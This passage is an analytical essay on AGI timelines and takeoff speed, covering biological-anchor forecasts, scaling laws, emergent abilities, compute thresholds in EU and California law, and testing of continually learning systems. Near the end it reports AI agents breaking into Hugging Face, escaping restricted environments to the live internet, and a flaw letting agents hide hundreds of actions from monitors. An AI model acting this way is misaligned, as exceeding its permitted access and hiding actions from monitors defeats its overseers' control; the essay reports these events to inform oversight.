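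Cotra's reply to objections of this kind was that training one huge model is an unusually crude method, and that if researchers found a better one first, transformative AI would come sooner than her model predicted. Epoch's guide therefore describes her result as a "soft upper bound" on the date. The reply works against Byrnes as long as the crude method would eventually succeed. If networks like today's can't reach AGI at any scale, the year when someone can afford to train a huge one is no guide to when AGI will arrive.

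### The anchors after six years

Developers have since used far more computation than the raw lifetime estimate. GPT-4's training in 2022 took 20 times as much. Outside estimates put xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 500 lifetimes. Extrapolating from that figure at 3.6 times a year, the recent growth rate for raw computation in Alexander's review, puts the largest runs of autumn 2026 at about 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

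Cotra stated her anchors in terms of 2020 methods, so comparing these runs with them requires adjusting for later improvements in algorithms. According to Alexander's review, algorithms have become about three times as efficient each year. Over five years that is a factor of 243, which makes Grok 4's training equivalent to about 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP with 2020 methods. That is about twelve times the lifetime anchor of 10²⁸, yet Grok 4 has not brought about anything like an industrial revolution. This is good evidence that the lifetime anchor was too low for neural networks, but it has no bearing on Byrnes's version of the estimate, which is about a different algorithm.

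If effective computation kept growing at 10.7 times a year from Grok 4's level, it would reach Epoch's median for the short horizon in 2028, the genome anchor in 2029, the medium horizon in 2030, the long horizon in 2033 and the evolution anchor in 2037. The later dates are hard to believe, because reaching the evolution anchor by 2037 would take almost three million times Grok 4's raw computation, and algorithms would have to keep improving at the same speed for another decade. Even the medium horizon would take about 800 times Grok 4's computation.

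Alexander concludes that Cotra was right about most of the difficult parts. More computation did produce better AI, and she came close on how much companies would spend and how fast prices would fall. Her large mistake was expecting algorithms to become 30% more efficient each year, when they improved by about 200% a year. Her main source was a study of image recognition, which found that the computation needed to match AlexNet had halved every 16 months. She assumed that progress toward transformative AI would be slower, because researchers can aim directly at a simple benchmark. Later research found instead that progress is faster on hard tasks, where there is more left to improve. Cotra had written that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other part of the model.

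Correcting the growth rates makes the estimated date much earlier. In 2023 Tom Davidson published a new version of the model in which AI helps with AI research, and got a median of 2043. When John Crox put Epoch's newer growth figures into Davidson's model in 2025, he got 2030. Alexander notes that this matches what many people in the field now expect, but their agreement doesn't confirm the date. Although the growth rates are measured, the amount of computation that AGI needs is as uncertain as it was in 2020.

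Alexander also considers very short horizons ruled out. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, had found that models that were not yet transformative could already do tasks that take people hours. But METR measures the length of tasks a trained model can complete, while Cotra's horizon is about how much experience it takes to improve a model during training. A model could learn from short examples and still do long tasks, so METR's results are only indirect evidence about the anchors.

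Yudkowsky expected a new kind of AI to make such calculations useless, but Alexander thinks it had not appeared by early 2026. The best candidate is the move around 2024 to models that reason at length before they answer. This sped up progress in a way that Cotra's model didn't measure, though Alexander thinks the change was too small to count. But he thinks Yudkowsky was basically right to predict that AGI would come before the 2050s.

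### Forecasts that depend on the route

Forecasters who think more training with known methods will be enough for human-level AGI now tend to give earlier dates than those who think it needs a new algorithm. Alexander puts the usual range at the late 2020s to the 2040s, and says later dates come mostly from people who think current methods will fail.

| Forecast | Date | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 2020 | 50% by 2052 | Biological anchors, with slow progress in algorithms |
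| Cotra, 2022 | About 2040 | Her own revised estimate |
| Davidson, 2023 | Median of 2043 | Cotra's approach, with AI speeding up AI research |
| Crox, 2025 | 2030 | Davidson's model with newer growth rates |
| Byrnes, 2025 | Probably 2030 to 2050 | A new learning algorithm, unlike a language model's |

The rows are not all forecasts of the same thing. Cotra's report was about transformative AI, while Byrnes gives "probably 5 to 25 years" for a new kind of AI that he expects to become superintelligent soon after it first looks impressive. He doubts it will take less than five years, because researchers seem to be far from finding the algorithm, but he notes that language models went from almost nothing in 2018 to GPT-4 in 2023. He also accepts that it could take longer than 25 years. There are no growth rates like Cotra's for predicting a discovery, so Byrnes's range can only be a judgment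 about how hard the problem is.

Ilya Sutskever also expects that more computation will not be enough. In his 2025 interview with Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, he said that the supply of text for pretraining is finite. He thought that a hundred times more scale would make a difference but would not transform everything. He called the years from 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling and said that the field was returning to an age of research, now with bigger computers. His main reason was that models generalise far worse than people. He compared a model to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, while another student practises for 100 hours, does well and has the better career.

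If raw computation continues to grow 3.6-fold a year, it will reach 100 times its 2025 level by the middle of 2029, so people will be able to check Sutskever's prediction fairly soon. The early evidence is mixed, since Astra did well on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3, but without saved notes it keeps nothing from one game to the next.

AGI will arrive by whichever of the two routes works first. Suppose a forecaster gives a 50% chance that known kinds of training will succeed by 2035, and an independent 20% chance that someone will find a better algorithm and train it by then. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (0.5 × 0.8), or 60%, so her overall date should be earlier than her date for either route alone. Yudkowsky used this argument against Cotra's date of 2052.

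The routes are not independent. If language models stop improving, companies may put much of their money and chips into looking for something else, which would make a new algorithm more likely. Investors might also give up on AI, as they have before, and leave the search to a few small groups. Either way, the clusters built for language models would still exist, and if Byrnes is right about how little computation a brain-like learner needs, whoever found the algorithm would already have more than enough chips to train it.

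## How sudden and how predictable the arrival would be

A machine that has to learn its abilities ought to give some warning, because it would develop them in stages. A child crawls, talks and reads long before she can do an adult's job. Similarly, a language model produces noise early in training, then grammatical nonsense, and later gets facts right. Developers save copies along the way and can test each one.

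The stages can be very short, though. Olsson and colleagues measured a sharp improvement in in-context learning over about 2.5 billion tokens of training. Olmo 3's larger model would have processed that many in under an hour, early in a run that lasted more than 44 days. A developer who tested one copy a day would see the ability appear between one test and the next.

A machine's training period therefore gives poor warning of human-level ability if the important stages pass quickly, if nobody can predict which ability comes next, if only the developer can observe the machine, or if the machine keeps learning after testing ends.

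### Insight or content

In late 2008, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson debated takeoff, the transition from roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI, on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. Yudkowsky thought one project could leave the rest of the world behind within weeks or even hours, but Hanson thought this very unlikely.

They disagreed mainly about where a mind gets its power. Hanson thought most of it comes from content, the huge stock of facts, skills and tricks a mind has accumulated. He admired Cyc and agreed with its creator, Lenat, that AI programs learned slowly mainly because they knew so little. Content accumulates piece by piece, and groups that own different pieces can trade them, so Hanson expected many projects to advance together. He thought the world economy might one day grow much faster, as it had after the invention of farming and again with industry, but he didn't expect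 one team to capture the gains.

Yudkowsky thought design insight mattered more than content. Human brains differ from chimpanzee brains in only a few ways, yet people build cities and no amount of content would enable a chimpanzee to build one. He expected an AI that could redesign itself, the seed AI of his earlier work, to find many design improvements like these in a row.

He compared this to the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942. When an atom splits, it releases neutrons that can split other atoms. Let k be the average number of further splits that each split causes. The reaction dies away if k is 0.99, but grows about 21,000-fold in 1,000 rounds if k is 1.01. The team raised k slowly, adding one layer of uranium and graphite at a time, but the reactor behaved quite differently once k passed 1. An AI would reach a similar point when each improvement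 it made to itself led, on average, to more than one further improvement.

The reactor also shows that an event can be both sudden and predictable. Fermi had measured the pile as it grew and calculated roughly which layer would start the chain reaction. Nobody has an equivalent theory of self-improving AI, so nobody can calculate how close today's systems are to a similar threshold.

Language models partly match what each man expected. Most of their knowledge comes from text that people accumulated over centuries, which fits Hanson's view. The leading developers have also stayed close together. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, as saying that the American ones are rarely more than a few months apart. But the models absorbed this knowledge through one general method of learning, without anyone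 having to write it piece by piece or trade it between projects, which is closer to Yudkowsky's picture.

### A worse version first

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher then at OpenAI, made the best-known case for gradual change in 2018. He argued that an AI able to do most scientific research would be very valuable, but a slightly worse one would be worth nearly as much, so somebody would build and sell that first, and an even weaker one before it. By the time the best version arrived, the economy would already have changed a great deal.

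Christiano called takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of 19% a year. The world economy now grows at about 3% a year, which doubles it in about 23 years. Even a slow takeoff, as he defines it, would therefore be the fastest growth in history and easy to notice.

In early 2022 Christiano and Yudkowsky looked for something to bet on. Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025, and Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached it in July 2025. The result slightly favours Yudkowsky, who gave it at least twice the probability, but both men thought it unlikely. It is better evidence that a particular ability can surprise experts on either side even when overall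 progress looks smooth.

### From unimpressive to superhuman in one run

Steve Byrnes thinks Christiano's argument fails for the new kind of learning algorithm that he expects to replace language models. In *Foom & Doom 1* he guesses that, once such an algorithm does anything impressive, developers will need 0 to 30 more person-years of research to make it superintelligent. He contrasts this with *AI 2027*, a scenario based on language models, in which the same progress takes millions of person-years. In calendar time, he expects the progress to take zero to two years. At the low end, a single training run would produce both the first impressive results and superintelligence, perhaps within the same week.

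A language model imitates human text, so it becomes useful early, but Byrnes expects imitation to take it only to about the level of the people who wrote the text. A brain-like learner would have to work things out for itself from the start. For most of its development, language models would outperform it at every task, and few people would pay attention to it. Byrnes argues that if it could reach human understanding by its own efforts, it could go further with a little more research and a longer run.

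He also can't think of an obstacle that would make the takeoff gradual. It would have to let the machine do impressive work but keep it from becoming superhuman, even after hundreds of person-years of research. More neurons, faster chips and many copies would each make a human-level learner better, and developers could add all of these quickly.

One critic replying to the essay suggested that inefficiency would hold back the first versions and that researchers would take years to remove it. The critic also expected developers to combine an early version with a language model, which would produce useful results sooner and spread the change over a longer period. Byrnes doubts that this combination would help, because a machine built to imitate would learn to repeat a puzzling remark instead of asking what it means, as a person would.

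Another critic argued from evolution, which can only keep changes that are useful at the time. If the brain's algorithm contains twenty separate innovations, for example, each must have helped on its own, so a machine with only some of them should already be useful. A third commenter answered that copying is different from evolving. Engineers improved the steam engine in small steps, but someone copying a modern one part by part may have nothing that runs until the last part is in place. I find this a good answer, although it doesn't show that the last part of the brain's algorithm will be the important one.

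According to the first critic, a version of AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that preceded AlphaZero, went from about the level of the thousandth-best human player to better than the best between the 15th and 40th hours of one training run. Yet Go programs as a whole took many years to get through the human range. So a training run can pass human level in about a day even when the field has moved slowly, and outsiders who followed the field would have had years of notice.

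The critic also estimated how much more computation a Go program needs to improve from skilled to far beyond any human. He measured skill in standard deviations, which show how widely players differ. He put the skilled player at 2 above the median and the superhuman program at 7.5, a gap of 5.5. From AlphaZero's record he estimated a gain of 2 to 4 standard deviations for each tenfold increase in computation, but he expects only about 1.2 when AI systems are matching top humans. If g is the gain per tenfold increase, crossing the gap takes 10^(5.5/g) times the computation. The last column assumes effective computation keeps growing 10.7-fold a year, the recent rate for language models.

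| Gain per tenfold increase | Extra computation | Time to get it |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 24 times | 1.3 years |
| 2 | 560 times | 2.7 years |
| 1.2 | 38,000 times | 4.5 years |

Help from AI may already be shortening these times. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) reports that METR found Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with AI assistance. Doubling the growth rate would halve the figures in the last column.

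Those times apply only if the first impressive system already fills one of the largest clusters. If it runs on ten chips, as Byrnes expects, its developers wouldn't have to wait for technology to improve. They could rent a thousand times as many chips, or sell the idea to a company with 400,000 of them and cover even the bottom row at once, provided the algorithm could use them all. The speed of takeoff therefore depends heavily on how much hardware the first impressive system needs, and one that needs only a few chips would be much more dangerous than one that needs a large cluster.

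*Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, written when GPT-4 was the largest model, argues that the discovery would take a lot of compute. According to the essay, evolution searched for efficient brain circuits for hundreds of millions of years and kept finding similar solutions, which researchers have since rediscovered as neural networks. A far more efficient design would have to be in a part of the search space that both had missed. The essay estimates that human-level training takes 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ FLOP and assumes that each further level takes ten times more. Even an AI that had seized all of the roughly one million high-end chips then in use would get only about 10²⁶ FLOP a day, so one further level from the top of the range would take it ten days.

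There are many more chips now, so the same calculation would give shorter times. The argument from evolution is also weakened because a solution that suits slow cells with a tight energy budget may not be the best one for chips. It still gives a reason to expect the first versions to need a lot of computation, while Byrnes's estimate of 0 to 30 person-years is based on little besides his view of the brain.

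To settle this, people would have to watch the first system that isn't based on a language model and does valuable work that language models can't do. If it was still no better than an ordinary professional after two more years and thirty person-years of work, Byrnes would be wrong. But if he is right, this observation would come too late for anyone to prepare.

### Forecasting a run before it starts

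For language models, developers can forecast one thing very accurately, which is the loss at the end of pretraining. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models of different sizes and in 2022 fitted this formula to the results:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

The symbols mean the following:

- L is the loss, averaged over the text.
- N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens.
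- E is the loss that would remain with unlimited weights and data, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The fitted value was 1.69.
- A and a describe how the loss falls as the model gets bigger. They were 406.4 and 0.34.
- B and b describe how it falls with more data. They were 410.7 and 0.28.

DeepMind's Chinchilla model had 70 billion weights and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens:

L = 1.69 + 406.4/(7 × 10¹⁰)^0.34 + 410.7/(1.4 × 10¹²)^0.28
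= 1.69 + 0.08 + 0.16
≈ 1.94

At a loss of 1.94, the 2022 model gives the correct token a geometric mean probability of about 14%. With ten times as much data, the last term falls to 0.09 and the mean rises to nearly 16%. The best possible predictor of text would reach about 18%, roughly four percentage points above the 2022 model.

The formula is less reliable far from the data it was fitted to. Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI refitted some of the same results in 2024 and got 1.82 for E. The two versions give Chinchilla nearly the same loss, 1.94 and 1.97, but they give different limits on how much further a very large model could improve.

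OpenAI used a simpler formula, with total computation in place of N and D, to forecast GPT-4's final loss. It fitted the curve to models that had used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation, made the forecast shortly after the run began, and reported in 2023 that the forecast had been accurate. OpenAI therefore knew months ahead how well the finished model would predict text.

### Why loss does not fix abilities

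People value a model for its skills, and an important skill may hardly affect its average loss. Suppose a skill matters for only one token in 10,000. If the probability the model assigns to the correct token in those cases rises from 1% to 90%, its average loss falls by ln(90)/10,000, or about 0.00045. That change is too small to notice in a forecast of the loss to two decimal places.

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. On one set of arithmetic problems, GPT-3's scores stayed close to zero in versions with fewer than 13 billion weights, then rose well above zero at that size. Examples like this suggested that a human-level ability might appear without warning.

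Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023 that many of these jumps come from how researchers score the tests. Suppose a model has to write a ten-digit number and gets no credit unless every digit is right. If each digit is right with probability p, independently of the others, the model's average score is p¹⁰. A model that gets each digit right half the time scores 0.1%, one that does so 90% of the time scores 35%, and one that does so 99% of the time scores 90%. The underlying skill improves steadily while the score seems to jump. Schaeffer and his colleagues found that over 92% of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under two scoring methods, neither of which gives partial credit.

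This explains many of the jumps, and it means forecasters can track correct digits instead of whole answers. But people often need every digit to be right, as with the account number for a bank transfer. Some jumps also remain under smoother scoring. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues reported in 2024 that models stayed at the level of guessing on certain tasks until their loss fell below a threshold, even when the score gave partial credit. Olsson and colleagues found the in-context learning jump by comparing losses, which don't depend on all-or-nothing marking.

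Forecasts of test scores have a mixed record:

- OpenAI forecast GPT-4's success on most of a set of programming problems from models with at most a thousandth of its computation. It also reported a test on which larger models had been getting worse and GPT-4 reversed the trend.
- Akshita Bhagia and colleagues (2024) used small models that took 1% of the computation of two much larger ones. They predicted the larger models' accuracy to within 2 percentage points on four multiple-choice tests, but missed by an average of 6.9 points on four others.
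- Ian Magnusson and colleagues (2025) asked only which of two sets of training text would produce the better model. Rankings of small models, with 150 million weights, gave the right answer for models with a billion weights about 80% of the time.
- Nicholas Lourie, Michael Hu and Kyunghyun Cho (2025) reviewed published data on how test scores change with scale, and found a predictable trend in only 39% of cases. Apparently harmless changes to an experiment could make a trend vanish.

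These success rates measure different things, so averaging them would be misleading. The 39% is the most relevant to AGI because it covers whether a trend exists at all. That figure may still be too favourable, because a forecaster can extend a trend only if smaller models have scores to extend, and no small model has a score for running a company for a year. Even the designers of ARC-AGI-3 did not foresee how efficiently Astra would play their games.

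Developers could test their forecasts by publishing, before each large training run, the scores they expect on a fixed list of tasks. The list would need to include tasks that all their earlier models had failed. If most of the forecasts for those tasks came true over several runs, developers would be able to predict new abilities before training. So far, most of the public forecasts are ones that developers chose to report after the run.

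### What outsiders can see

Governments can keep track of who is training large models even if nobody can forecast the models' abilities. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that figure or learning that it will. It must then evaluate the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. A 2025 California law uses a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP to define the models it covers.

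Lawmakers chose computation as their measure because a developer can estimate it before training, when nobody can measure the finished model's abilities. A training run of 10²⁵ FLOP is also hard to hide. At the rate Olmo 3's chips achieved, it would take ten chips over a century, or 10,000 chips about 39 days. A cluster of 10,000 chips draws roughly 14 megawatts, as much as more than ten thousand homes.

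The European compute threshold becomes less useful as algorithms improve. Training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2022. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a developer could match it four years later with about 2.5 × 10²³ FLOP, a fortieth of the threshold. The Commission can change the threshold, and it can designate a smaller model on other grounds if it knows that the model exists.

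Events in 2026 showed that developers can stop a large training run. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. OpenAI also found early evidence that its next model, Astra, might be able to carry out extremely serious cyberattacks. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

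OpenAI also described a new monitoring system, which uses about 20% as much computation as the activity it monitors. When it detects a likely breach of an important security boundary, it alerts staff, who have 30 minutes to show that the alarm is false. If they can't, they are supposed to stop the activity.

A second pause followed in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. According to the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI said that agents it had set to look for weaknesses escaped their restricted environments and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses the agents found and resumed training on 1 October.

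The pauses are good evidence that a company can interrupt training when it wants to. They also weaken the comparison with childhood, because a model in training, unlike a small child, can break into another company's computers. The model that got out in September had not yet been released, so a government that waits for a model's release before examining it may be too late.

Outsiders learned of these events late and only in part. OpenAI announced on 23 October that training had resumed more than three weeks earlier. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that earlier in the year METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI told them it had since fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had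 not verified this.

Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model from November to at least January to improve its security and alignment. UNN reports that no incident prompted the delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see when pretraining begins, so the company is the only source for both the plan and the delay. The writer still believes something was delayed, because Anthropic also mentioned a delay in a filing to investors, where a false statement carries legal risk. An independent inspector with access to the cluster's records could settle the matter, and a regulator could require one.

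None of this would help much if Byrnes is right about how little hardware training would need. He guesses one consumer graphics card could train a human-level learner from scratch, though he expects researchers to use something like ten data-centre chips, which together draw about as much power as a handful of electric ovens. He thinks tens of thousands of groups around the world could do the training, and that knowing the location of every giant data centre would help only a little.

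His figures aren't quite consistent. He suggests that a single consumer card might take many months, but on his estimate of about 2 × 10²² FLOP, a card that sustained 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, which is fast for today's cards, would need more than six years. The learner would have to use several times less computation than he estimates. But 2 × 10²² FLOP is already a five-hundredth of the European threshold, so the difference between one card and ten chips hardly matters for regulators.

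The clearest evidence for Byrnes's view would be a system trained from random weights with about 10²² FLOP that matched a leading language model at unfamiliar work. The system would have to learn without a larger model's answers, because otherwise its abilities would also depend on the computation used to train that model. If researchers keep trying and the best small systems stay far behind, computation thresholds will remain a reasonable way to find the dangerous models, as long as governments keep lowering the thresholds.

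### Tests describe the machine on one day

Most safety tests take place before release, on the assumption that the system won't change afterward. This is roughly true of a model with fixed weights, but testers can still underestimate what it can do. Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 depended heavily on the harness, and a user may build a better one a month after testing ends.

With continual learning, the assumption fails altogether. Byrnes points out that such a system might not understand something on the day of the test and then work it out later. A finding in March that it could not plan a cyberattack would be weak evidence of what it could do in June, and might be weak evidence even a week later if the system learned fast. At 100 times human speed, the six months that Patel allowed for a new employee to become useful would shrink to less than two days.

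Suppose a test finds that a machine would have to become m times better at something before it was dangerous, and that its ability doubles every d months. The result then stays valid for:

t = d × log₂(m)

A machine that has one-eighth of the ability at the danger level and doubles its ability every two months reaches that level in six months. If it doubles every week, it gets there in three weeks, which could easily be less time than a careful evaluation takes. The formula also assumes steady improvement, which testers can't rely on because of the jumps described earlier.

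Laws that count training computation have the same weakness. The EU's AI Act, according to its preamble, counts the computation developers use to improve a model before deployment, including pretraining, fine-tuning and generating synthetic training data. A learner could be deployed below the threshold and do most of its learning afterwards, while working for customers. If the developer pooled what thousands of copies had learned, as Patel suggested to Sutskever, no single customer would see how much the system had improved.

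Testers would need to regularly examine the copies in use. Each time, they could give the same new tests, with the same harness, to a copy frozen at release, so that any difference in results came from learning. If the copies in use were still no better than the frozen copy at dangerous tasks after a year of work, a test at release would be enough for that kind of machine. If they kept improving on the frozen copy at those tasks, the developer would need permission to keep the machine running as well as to release it.
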